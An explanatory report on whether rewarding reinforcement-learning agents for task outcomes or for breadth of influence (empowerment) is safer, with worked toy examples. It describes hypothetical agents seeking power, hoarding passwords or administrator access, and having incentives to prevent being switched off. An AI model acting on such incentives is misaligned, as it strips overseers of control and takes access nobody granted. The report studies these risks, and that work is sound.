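# Rewarding an agent for what it can do or for what it achieves: which is safer in open worlds?

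## The two kinds of objective and the question of which is safer

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Designers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, a scoring rule assigns numbers to the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to do more of what scored well. The scoring rule is the agent's objective. It is usually a task reward, which scores named outcomes such as delivering a parcel or winning a game. It can also be a repertoire objective, which scores how wide a range of things the agent can do or influence, regardless of what it uses that range for. The choice may affect how often an agent ends up gathering resources, access or influence that nobody meant it to have, and there are serious arguments on both sides about which objective makes this more likely.

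Suppose designers train the same agent twice from scratch in a game like Minecraft. The agent starts with nothing in a randomly generated landscape, where a player can cut wood, build a crafting table, make tools, mine stone and iron, and fight monsters. In one run, the designers reward it for obtaining a diamond, and in the other, for reaching positions from which it could do as many different things as possible.

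Both runs resemble published work. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained Dreamer, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a staged curriculum. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, worked in Crafter, a simpler game modelled on Minecraft. They gave their agents no task reward and scored them only on an estimate of how much influence they could exert from where they stood. The agents gathered wood and saplings, built crafting tables, made tools, walled themselves in when enemies appeared, and learned to dodge or kill zombies.

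An agent rewarded for influence and one rewarded for obtaining a diamond would behave similarly for a long time, since both need wood, a table, pickaxes and a way of staying alive. Their behaviour would differ once they had a diamond. According to *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), an episode of the ObtainDiamond competition ends when the agent dies, obtains a diamond or reaches the 15-minute limit, so an agent that succeeds has nothing left to gain. The score that Ji and colleagues used adds up influence over every step and sets no amount at which the task is complete.

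### Policies, rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state, meaning everything about it that matters for what happens next, and the agent picks an action. In the version of Crafter that Ji and colleagues used, the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing the part of the world it can perceive, and chooses among 17 actions such as moving, crafting, eating and attacking. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number that is very often zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

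They do not add up at face value. Designers normally discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that lies *t* steps ahead by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The agent then tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Hafner and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.997, so a reward loses half its weight in about 231 steps and keeps only about 5% of its original value after 1,000. According to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, getting a diamond takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and experienced human players need about 20 minutes to do it. At the first step, the discounted value of the diamond is therefore practically zero. This is a good reason to also reward milestones along the way, such as logs, planks, pickaxes and iron, as the competition did.

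Discounting also affects safety. Collecting tools, stores and access takes effort now and helps later, so under a task reward an agent with γ near 0 has hardly any reason to do it, while an agent with γ near 1 may have plenty. Two agents with the same reward can therefore accumulate very different amounts.

Minecraft is an open world, meaning an environment too large and varied for its designers to list all the outcomes in advance. Chess is also enormous, but a game can end only in a win, a loss or a draw, so a reward can cover every outcome. A reward for a Minecraft agent, or for a robot in an office, will cover a few things and leave out nearly everything else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, and an agent may then disrupt the rest badly for a tiny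 gain on the task.

### Why designers want to reward a repertoire

One practical reason is that a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives a learning algorithm almost nothing to learn from, because the agent scores zero until it first completes the task. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in a Minecraft-like world that rewarded only mining a diamond, and PPO made negligible progress. A repertoire objective can reward the agent much earlier. For example, a pickaxe expands what the agent can do as soon as the agent holds it, even if there is no diamond nearby.

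After a billion steps of training without a task reward, the agents of Ji and colleagues unlocked 7 to 8 of Crafter's 22 achievements in a typical episode. That is clearly better than the best earlier method without a task reward, which unlocked about 5.5, but it is still only about a third of the achievements.

The other reason is that designers often do not know what they will want the agent for. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would immediately say it is, even with no bottle to open and without comparing how their lives might go with and without the corkscrew. Most would also rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues suggest that these preferences have preparedness in common, and they propose to measure it by empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's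 choice of behaviour can carry into the future state of its world. Similarly, the designers of a household robot cannot list next year's errands, but they can guess that a robot able to open doors, carry trays and find things will be more useful than one that can't.

There is some evidence from people as well. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared adults, children and artificial agents playing Crafter and found that people's progress in exploring the game correlated with their empowerment. This does not establish that the players were seeking empowerment, because someone who explores well will pick up tools, and tools raise empowerment whatever the player intends.

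### Power as a means and power as an end

Repertoire objectives are attractive because they reward an agent for being able to do many things, but this also worries people, because that ability is close to what we ordinarily mean by power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with most things a person might want, while someone who is tied up has very little power. An action seeks power if it leads to states in which the agent has more power than the alternatives would give it. This definition doesn't require malice or control over others, so it covers an agent that makes a pickaxe as well as one that copies every password on a company's network.

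Power-seeking is instrumental when the agent gains power to reach some other goal, as when the diamond hunter collects iron to get the diamond. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a familiar list of things useful for almost any final goal, including staying in existence, resources, information and open options, and observes that many if not all of them count as power. Power-seeking is terminal when power is itself what the objective scores or what the agent wants. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) describes a case that separates the two. An agent must choose between a region with many possible actions and a region with few, and both yield the same short-term reward. An agent that considers only that reward may be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment chooses the region where it has more control.

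The example depends on the words "in the short term". A task-rewarded agent that looks further ahead may expect the region with more actions to yield more reward eventually, and so make the same choice as an agent rewarded for what it can do, but for a different reason. An observer who saw only the choice could not tell the two agents apart. Their behavior might differ later, once more power no longer helped with the task.

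Also, the fact that power would be useful to an agent does not mean the agent will pursue it regardless of the consequences. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of money, which would help with many of Thorstad's goals. It does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A trained agent may or may not have something that restrains it in the same way.

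### Side effects and overreach

A side effect is a change to the world that the agent's objective neither requires nor measures. The standard example is a robot that must cross a room as quickly as possible and breaks a vase standing on the shortest path. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares this with a robot that has to make an omelette. Both robots do something irreversible, but only the second has to, because an omelette requires broken eggs. A rule against all irreversible change would protect the vase but also make the omelette impossible.

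Overreach is taking more resources, access or influence than the people in charge intended, even if nothing is damaged. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Its owners would prefer it not to be there even if it never spilled any water.

The distinction matters for comparing objectives because side effects depend on what the objective counts, while overreach depends on what people intended. Suppose an agent is scored on the variety of things it could do with its inventory, and it strips a hillside to fill that inventory. The bare hillside is a side effect. Because the objective rewards the stockpile, the stockpile isn't a side effect, but it may well be overreach. A comparison that counted only side effects would leave it out, and so would tend to make repertoire objectives look safer than they are. It would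 also leave out a task-rewarded agent that broke nothing but acquired far more access than its task needed.

### The score and what the agent comes to want

So far we have treated the objective as the agent's aim, but the two can differ. The objective is a rule that designers apply during training. Training produces a policy, which may steer towards something that was only correlated with a high score. Here, saying that an agent "wants" something means that it keeps bringing that thing about when its circumstances change.

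Thorstad recounts a well-known case in which researchers trained an agent in a game that rewarded it for opening chests, which required collecting keys. The agent learned to pursue keys as well as chests. When the researchers put it in an environment with many keys, it gathered the keys and ignored the chests. The game had rewarded an outcome, but the agent had learned to pursue a means to it.

The same thing could happen with forms of power greater than keys. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how an agent that repeatedly finds power helpful for its tasks might come to seek power for its own sake, even if it was rewarded only for the tasks. The reverse can presumably happen too, with a repertoire objective producing an agent that has a fixed habit of collecting wood and no general interest in influence. Thorstad doubts that examples like the keys tell us much about more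 capable systems, because they rely on very simple agents. Thorstad expects a system trained on a far wider range of situations to make fewer mistakes of this kind. That seems plausible for confusing keys with chests, but it is less reassuring about power. Power is useful in a wide range of situations, so more varied training would not obviously teach an agent to distinguish it from success.

### Four answers

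Few of the researchers cited here set out to compare the two kinds of objective directly, but their arguments support four different answers to the question of which is safer.

Repertoire objectives may be the more dangerous kind, because they make power an end in itself. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that maximising empowerment directly leads an agent to seek power, even when power brings no immediate reward. For an agent rewarded for completing a task, power is a means to that task, and beyond some point more of it no longer helps.

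However, the choice may make little difference, because task rewards also lead agents to seek power. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent maximising its reward over an unlimited future has a motive to stop people from switching it off. A repertoire objective would then only make an existing incentive explicit.

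There is also an argument that repertoire objectives are safer. An agent rewarded for keeping its options open has a reason not to destroy what it cannot restore. It also has no badly chosen target, such as curing cancer as fast as possible, to pursue at everyone's expense. In a small experiment in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), adding empowerment to the reward for reaching a goal led an agent to choose a longer, safer path over a short, dangerous one.

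Which objective is safer may depend on what the score counts and whose abilities it measures. Ji and colleagues counted only the contents of the agent's inventory, because an agent rewarded for control over its own health could raise its score by learning to harm itself. Amodei and colleagues note that a button that can cut the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment. A designer could instead score the options open to the people around the agent, and hoarding tools or locking doors might then lower the agent's score.

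## Stating exactly what a repertoire objective scores

Amodei and colleagues noted that a button that can cut the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit to an agent's empowerment. The switch on a desk lamp would add just as much, because empowerment measures influence using information theory, which was developed to study how much information can be sent over a noisy line.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

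Information theory begins with uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

This gives 1 bit for a fair coin, 3 bits for a choice among eight equally likely outcomes, and 0 bits for a certain outcome. Some papers use natural logarithms and measure in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y:

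I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose a panel has two buttons and a lamp that can turn red or green, and someone presses the two buttons equally often. If each button always produces its own colour, the mutual information between button and colour is 1 bit. If the colour doesn't depend on the button, it is 0. If each button produces its own colour nine times out of ten and the other colour otherwise, it is about 0.53 bits.

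These figures depend on the person using both buttons. Someone who only ever pressed the left one would transmit nothing, even with a perfect panel, because there would be nothing to find out from the lamp. Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the signals could achieve:

C = max<sub>p(x)</sub> I(X; Y)

Capacity therefore describes the panel, regardless of who presses the buttons. It also measures causal influence, which mutual information alone does not. The mutual information between umbrellas and rain is the same in both directions, but opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain. Salge and colleagues therefore require that we set the signal from outside and observe what follows, rather than just observe which signals and results occur together. Otherwise an agent would get credit for changes that merely coincided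 with its actions.

### Empowerment as a maximum

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied this idea to agents. They treated a sequence of n actions as the signal, and the reading of the agent's sensors n steps later as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. For an agent in state s,

E(s) = max<sub>p(a)</sub> I(A; S′ | s)

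where A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the later sensor reading, and p(a) gives the probability of choosing each sequence. An agent with a hundred actions that all have the same perceived result has an empowerment of zero.

The maximum is hypothetical because it assumes an agent that chooses its actions to send as much information as possible into its own future. An agent that seeks empowerment uses this maximum to measure what it could do from each state, then goes where the value is highest. It does not usually choose its own actions to send as much information as possible.

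In a deterministic world, where every sequence has exactly one result, the formula becomes much simpler. Once we know the actions, no uncertainty about the result remains, so H(S′ | A) is 0 and the mutual information is just H(S′). Entropy is greatest when all the possible results are equally likely. The agent can make them so by picking one sequence for each result and choosing among those at random. If it can reach N states, each then has probability 1/N, and

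E = −Σ (1/N) log₂ (1/N) = log₂ N

On an open grid, for example, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has 3,125 different five-step sequences. These sequences end in only 61 different cells, so the agent's five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits.

Because of the logarithm, each extra option of the same sort adds less than the last. Going from one reachable cell to two adds one bit, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about 0.0014 bits. But returns don't diminish when the agent gains control of separate things, so the logarithm doesn't reliably limit accumulation. A switch that the agent can set independently of everything else doubles the number of reachable states, so it adds one bit whether it is the agent's first switch or its thousandth. It also adds one bit whatever it is connected to, so the million houses count for no more than the lamp.

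It would be easier to leave out the maximum and assume that the agent chooses evenly among its actions. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show what this would miss. Imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. If it chooses evenly, it ends up in state 2 one time in a hundred, and the mutual information is

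−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01

which is between 0.05 and 0.06 nats. By that measure the agent has almost no influence. The maximum instead puts half the probability on the last action and half on the others, which gives ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. That is exactly one bit, as it should be for an agent with two distinct choices.

The maximum is the better measure for anyone worried about overreach. If 99 commands on a server print the date and one deletes the backups, the danger comes from that one command. But using the maximum also rewards an agent trained on empowerment for having a dangerous command, even if the agent never has a reason to use it.

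Jung and colleagues also describe a small world with a trap, a state in which every action has the same result and empowerment is therefore zero. From one other state, most five-step sequences end in the trap. If the agent chooses evenly among these sequences, it appears to have the equivalent of 1.14 options. Empowerment uses the maximum over all ways of choosing, which is still 2 options, one of which is to fall into the trap. So a state doesn't lose empowerment just because a careless agent would fall into the trap from there, provided that a careful one could avoid it.

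### Replacing actions with skills

Finding this maximum takes a lot of computation. An agent with five actions has nearly ten million ten-step sequences, and the standard procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, requires the probability of each result after each sequence. In larger worlds, researchers usually replace action sequences with skills. They give the policy a label z along with its observations and train it to behave differently for each label. The objective then becomes I(Z; S), the mutual information between the label and the states the agent reaches.

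*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives the example of an agent with three skills. One always ends in state 1 and the other two always end in state 2. The agent effectively has only two options, so the mutual information between skill and final state is at most one bit. The third skill would raise that limit only if it ended in a third state.

The same quantity can take two forms:

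I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S | Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(S) − H(S | Z) is high when the skills reach many different places and each one reaches its own place reliably. H(Z) − H(Z | S) is high when someone who sees only where the agent has got to can tell which skill it was using. A classifier, meaning a network that learns to infer the label from the state, can do this job. If q(z | s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and p(z) is how often that label comes up in training, the agent's reward is

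r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Gregor and colleagues trained 30 skills on a grid where a random push moved the agent after one step in five. Each skill's label came up with probability 1/30. The reward is ln 30, about 3.4 nats, when the classifier gives the right label a probability of 1. It is 0 when that probability is 1/30, the level of chance, and about −1.2 when it is 1%. The trained skills headed for different parts of the grid.

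*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) describes the general procedure, which alternates between training the classifier to recognise skills from recent behaviour and training the policy to make those skills easier to recognise.

On average, this reward cannot exceed the true mutual information, because no classifier can do better than the true probabilities. It is therefore a lower bound on the agent's influence. That is good enough for training, but in a safety check, underestimating influence is the more dangerous error. A low score may mean that the agent has little influence or that the classifier has failed to detect it.

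The score doesn't depend on distance either. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that skills which barely move a robot arm can score as well as skills which swing it across a table, if the classifier can tell them apart. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, tried to push skills apart by also rewarding random actions, because a skill that acts randomly stays recognisable only if no other skill is nearby. Their simulated robots learned to run, hop and do flips.

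But in Park and colleagues' tests on a robot arm, this method produced skills that moved the gripper but not the object beside it. Their method measures the distance between two states by how rarely the current skills produce the change, −log p(s′ | s), and rewards the agent for travelling far by that measure. The arm then learned to push the object around, although the reward did not single out the object. This probably makes the skills more useful, but it also directs them at things outside the agent's body, where most side effects happen.

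### Holding influence and using it

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, separate two quantities that earlier work sometimes ran together. Effective empowerment is the influence that a particular set of skills π does exert from a starting state s₀:

E<sub>eff</sub>(π, s₀) = I<sup>π</sup>(Z; S₊ | s₀)

Here S₊ is the state at some random later moment. Potential empowerment is the most influence that any set of skills could exert from the same state:

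E<sub>pot</sub>(s₀) = max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>eff</sub>(π, s₀)

Their example is a hiker at the summit of a mountain. The hiker could take any trail down, so potential empowerment is high there even if the hiker never leaves. Effective empowerment comes from actually going down by different trails on different occasions.

An agent trained on potential empowerment maximises Σ γ<sup>t</sup> E<sub>pot</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>), so it moves to the state where potential empowerment is highest and has no reason to leave. In one of the grid worlds that Ji and colleagues tested, a key opened areas that were otherwise closed. The agent fetched the key, went to the middle of the area it could now enter, and stayed there.

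An unused key does no harm in a grid world, but in an office, an agent with this objective might collect passwords and keep them, which would raise a worry about overreach. Its score would also fall if someone took a password back. With effective empowerment, the worry is more about side effects, because the agent earns its score by carrying out skills with recognisably different results, so it has to keep making changes nobody asked for.

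In practice the two can work together. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues trained one policy to move to influential states and a set of skills to start from wherever that policy stopped, which they describe as gathering power and then spending it. The skills' score estimated the potential empowerment at that spot, and this estimate served as the first policy's reward.

Training only on effective empowerment doesn't rule out gathering. In one experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues, an agent that started in a narrow hallway learned to leave it for a large room, where its skills were easier to tell apart. An agent could presumably learn to fetch a key for the same reason.

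What an agent can do now may also differ from what it could learn to do. Gregor and colleagues argue that an agent should head for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, even if it has more control elsewhere today. A safety team that tested only the agent's current skills could therefore underestimate how much a state is worth to it.

### How this differs from curiosity

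Designers can use several other scores to train an agent without a task reward. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) lists curiosity (both novelty and surprise), learning progress, and competence at goals the agent sets for itself. The table gives a typical rule for each, with empowerment for comparison.

| Score | Typical rule | As the agent gets to know its world |
|---|---|---|
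| Novelty | 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s | Falls with every visit |
| Prediction error | Squared difference between the predicted and the actual next state | Falls, except where results are random |
| Learning progress | Prediction error before learning minus the error after it | Falls to zero when there is nothing left to learn |
| Goals mastered | Number of goals the agent reaches at least 90% of the time | Stays up while the agent keeps the ability |
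| Empowerment | max I(actions; future state) | Stays up while the options remain |

An agent scored on novelty tries a lever a few times and moves on, but one scored on empowerment may stay beside it indefinitely, because being able to pull the lever is still worth as much as before. Salge and colleagues note that an agent may have high empowerment while knowing little about its surroundings, in which case the objective, unlike curiosity, gives it no reason to explore. Random noise, such as static on a television, keeps a prediction-error score high forever but adds nothing to empowerment, because the agent's actions don't affect it.

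A curious agent can still overreach, for example by breaking into a locked room to see what is inside. Once it has looked, it gains nothing by keeping access to the room. This is less reassuring in an open world, because the agent could always find another room to break into.

Counting mastered goals comes closest to empowerment. If the goals are the N states the agent can reach in a deterministic world, the count is N and the empowerment is log₂ N, so both rank the agent's possible positions in the same order. The two measures differ when people write the list of goals, because the agent then gets no credit for anything it can do that isn't on the list.

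### What a designer has to specify

The definition of empowerment leaves several choices to the designer, and two agents with nominally the same objective can behave very differently depending on those choices.

The score depends partly on which variables count. In a companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in each hand counts as well.

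In *All Else Being Equal*, Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the open grid. When the agent's sensors registered only its own position, its five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. When they also registered the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because finishing in the same cell with the box in different places now counted as different outcomes. The world and the available actions were the same in both cases.

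An agent gains from being able to control whatever the designer includes in the score. If the score covers where people are or what they do, the agent gains from being able to move them or influence their behaviour. It has no direct reason to preserve what the designer leaves out. Restricting the score doesn't restrict what the agent knows, though. In Crafter, for example, Ji and colleagues scored only the inventory, but the policy still received the full observation and could use things it wasn't rewarded for controlling.

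Zhou and colleagues propose counting the agent's control over its own store of knowledge instead of over the outside world. Their example is a library of small melody-playing programs that the agent can combine and modify. Such an agent would get no direct reward from controlling its surroundings, but it might still seek computing power or access to information, since both help it acquire knowledge.

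The designer must also choose a horizon, which is how many steps ahead the objective covers. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of one step, an agent shut in a tiny room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field, as long as no wall blocks its next step. With a very long horizon in a small world, the agent can reach every cell from every other cell, so all positions score the same and the objective gives it no guidance. An open world is unlikely to be small enough for this to happen.

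At intermediate horizons, looking further ahead can change which places score highest. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues set the horizon with the discount factor γ. The average horizon is one step at γ = 0.5 and 19 steps at γ = 0.95. In a grid of two rooms joined by a door, the highest scores were in the middle of each room at the shorter horizon and at the door at the longer one. An agent at the door keeps its options open, but it can also block everyone else. The equivalent on a computer network might be an administrator's account.

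An agent scored on its short-term influence can still have reason to plan far ahead. If a designer measures influence over the next five steps but adds up the scores with a discount factor γ close to 1, the agent has reason to spend many steps reaching a position where its five-step influence is strong.

Next, the designer must say whether the agent commits to a fixed sequence of actions or can react to what happens. Gregor and colleagues built a grid world where this matters a lot. A narrow corridor leads to an open square laid out like a chessboard. On half of the square's cells, the only safe moves are left and right, and on the other half they are up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner that takes a long time to escape. Even safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on.

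The square has very little empowerment when measured with fixed sequences, and an agent seeking empowerment prefers to stay in the corridor. With reactive skills, the agent learned to move around the square safely. Fixed sequences can badly underestimate what an observant agent can do in an unpredictable world. This also applies when people cause the unpredictability, since a guard who steps in the way will defeat most fixed plans, but a reactive skill can include going round the guard.

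Finally, the designer must decide when to give the reward. Gregor and colleagues rewarded the agent once, at the end of each skill, so influence along the way counted only if it helped the agent reach a recognisable final state. Eysenbach and colleagues rewarded it at every step, and the potential-empowerment objective also sums reward over time. An agent that holds a constant E bits forever receives a discounted total of E/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this total is 100E, so switching the agent off takes away the equivalent of a hundred steps of influence.

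If an agent can influence when an episode ends, a constant in the reward formula can determine whether it gains or loses by being switched off. Because a probability is never greater than 1, log q(z | s) is never positive. If that were the whole reward, continuing could only lower the agent's total, and its best plan would often be to end the episode as soon as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues also subtract log p(z), which with 30 equally likely skills adds 3.4 nats to the reward at every step. When the classifier gives the right label a probability of 50%, the agent then receives about 2.7 nats instead of −0.7. In episodes of fixed length, the constant makes no difference to what the agent learns.

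## Working out what each objective prefers in a small world

In a world with about a dozen states, we can calculate exactly which plan each objective favors and how large a bonus for breadth must be to change that plan. We invented both worlds in this section for this report, and nobody has trained an agent in them. The calculations assume that the agent knows its world and always finds the highest-scoring plan, so they show what behavior each objective rewards, and a trained agent may behave differently.

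### Three exits

An agent starts in a room with three equally long exits that lock behind it. The first leads to a workshop, where the agent can reach any of eight end states, such as eight different objects it might build. The second leads to a corridor with two end states. The third switches the agent off, which counts as one end state. Actions are deterministic, and the score treats all 11 end states as distinct. The agent has to leave the first room. If it could stay, a repertoire objective would keep it there, because all 11 end states are reachable from that room, giving it a score of log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits.

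Taking the same logarithm for each exit gives 3 bits for the workshop, 1 bit for the corridor and 0 bits for being switched off. An agent with only this objective always goes to the workshop, whatever is in the corridor. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that if people want a goal state that isn't highly empowered, an agent maximising empowerment will not seek it out.

With a task reward, the answer depends on the task. If we know nothing about the task, we can model that by drawing each end state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the 11 end states is then equally likely to be the best. Eight of them lie behind the workshop, so the best one is there in 8/11 of cases, or about 73%.

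The last column of the table is closer to Turner and colleagues' measure of power, which is roughly the reward an agent could obtain from a state, averaged over many possible tasks. It assumes that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best of *n* end states is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average.

| Exit | End states | Repertoire score | Chance that the best end state is here | Average reward of the best end state here |
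|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 8 | 3 bits | 8/11 (73%) | 0.89 |
| Corridor | 2 | 1 bit | 2/11 (18%) | 0.67 |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits | 1/11 (9%) | 0.50 |

All three measures rank the exits in the same order, but by different margins. The workshop scores three times as high as the corridor in bits and only a third higher in average attainable reward.

Now suppose the task is to leave a parcel at one particular end state in the corridor, which gives a reward of 1, while every other end state gives 0. The task agent always takes the corridor. The 8/11 figure came entirely from our not knowing the task. Turner and colleagues show the same reversal in their own small world, where specifying a single reward makes the exit with fewer options certain to be the best. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) accepts the similar criticism that theorems about power-seeking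 get their generality from the assumed distribution of rewards. The 8/11 figure is therefore a poor guide to an agent that has learned a task we know, but it is more relevant to one whose learned aim could be almost anything.

The figure also depends on the rewards being independent. If the eight workshop end states are the same chair in eight colours and always earn the same reward, the workshop amounts to one draw out of four, so its chance of holding the best end state falls to 1/4 while its repertoire score stays at 3 bits. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this for worlds with a finite number of states. High potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward if the possible rewards are evenly spread, but if they are not, a highly empowered state may offer no such ability.

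### Adding a bonus for breadth

Designers often add the two kinds of score together. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, did this for simulated robots, which performed better early in training than robots trained with leading methods and were competitive by the end. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers typically give such a bonus a fixed weight, which they tune by hand.

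Let the parcel be worth 1 and each bit be worth *b*. If the agent receives the bonus once, on entering a room, the workshop earns it 3*b* and the corridor earns it 1 + *b*. The agent chooses the workshop when

3*b* > 1 + *b*, so when *b* > 0.5

At *b* = 0.6, for example, the workshop is worth 1.8 and the corridor 1.6. The bonus therefore leads the agent to give up a guaranteed delivery of the parcel for options it may never use.

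Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, give a general condition that rules this out. In a one-step choice like this one, the task's best action stays best if the largest difference the added term can make is smaller than the task reward at stake. Here that means 3*b* < 1, so the condition guarantees delivery only below *b* = 1/3, although the agent delivers up to *b* = 0.5. In an open world, a designer would rarely know either the largest difference or the reward at stake. Wu and colleagues also note that a weight can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the task reward. If the parcel were worth 10, the agent would deliver up to *b* = 5.

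The threshold changes far more if the agent receives the bonus at every step, as it does under the potential-empowerment objective. Suppose the agent has to wait *T* steps in whichever room it enters before it can finish. The workshop then earns it 3*bT* and the corridor 1 + *bT*, so the agent chooses the workshop when

*b* > 1/(2*T*)

At *T* = 100 the threshold is 0.005, a hundredth of its earlier value. Equivalently, an agent with weight *b* delivers the parcel only if the wait is shorter than 1/(2*b*) steps, which is 25 steps at *b* = 0.02. A designer who tested the objective at that weight with waits of 20 steps would see the agent deliver every parcel, but it would deliver none if the waits were 100 steps.

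These figures leave out discounting, which can move the threshold either way. With γ = 0.95 and a wait of 100 steps, if the parcel's reward comes at the end of the wait, it is worth about 0.006 at the start, while the bonus begins at once, so the threshold falls to about 0.00015. If the reward comes on arrival and the bonus follows, the threshold rises to about 0.025.

The agent can also neglect the task without going to the workshop. Suppose it is in the corridor and can decide when to finish. Waiting one more step earns it *b*, because it still has two end states to choose from, and loses it 1 − γ, because the parcel's reward comes a step later. At γ = 0.95, it will put off the delivery forever if *b* exceeds 0.05. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated essay, gives the general condition that an endless stream of bonuses beats a single task reward when the stream's discounted total is larger. Garg,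 Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, mention the same danger in practice, as adding empowerment to the reward can keep an agent from leaving states where its empowerment is high.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) calculates a similar result for a machine whose alarm may or may not ring one day. At startup the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the machine's display stays off, or skip the question and keep a working display whose digit it can change by pressing buttons. The working display gives the agent one bit of empowerment at every second step, and the answer about the alarm gives it none, so an agent that maximises empowerment never asks, at any discount factor between 0 and 1. If we made the answer worth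 1 and left out discounting, an empowerment bonus of just over 0.02 per bit would make the display worth more than the answer over 100 steps.

### A shortcut that destroys options

In the second world, two routes lead to the same goal, which is again worth 1. The short route takes two steps but wrecks equipment on the way, leaving the agent with one of the eight states it could otherwise have reached afterwards. The long route takes three steps and preserves all eight. With a discount factor of 0.95, the task reward is worth

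0.95² = 0.9025 by the short route

0.95³ ≈ 0.857 by the long route

An agent with only the task reward takes the shortcut. It gains about 0.045 and loses seven of its eight options, but the reward doesn't include that loss.

Now add a one-off bonus of *b* for each bit of options that remains when the agent reaches the goal. The long route leaves 3 bits and the short route leaves 0, so the agent takes the long route when

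3*b* > 0.045, so when *b* is greater than about 0.015

This treats the bonus as undiscounted. If we discount it along with the task reward, the threshold is about 0.0175, which makes little difference.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) tested a related bonus in small grid worlds. The bonus rewarded the agent for being able to reach many possible goals after finishing its current task. In one world, a vase stood on the shortest path. The agent broke it in every episode without the bonus and walked round it with the bonus. In another, the agent had to push a box out of its way. With the task reward alone, it pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could move it again. With the bonus, it took a slightly longer path and left the box movable. A simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state stopped the agent from breaking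 the vase but not from pushing the box into the corner, because pushing the box in any direction made the starting state unreachable.

These results came from exact calculations of the bonus. When Krakovna and colleagues estimated it with a neural network instead, side effects fell from 1 per episode to 0.12 with the vase and 0.22 with the box. This suggests that a bonus for breadth can prevent damage in small worlds, though less reliably when the agent has to estimate the bonus.

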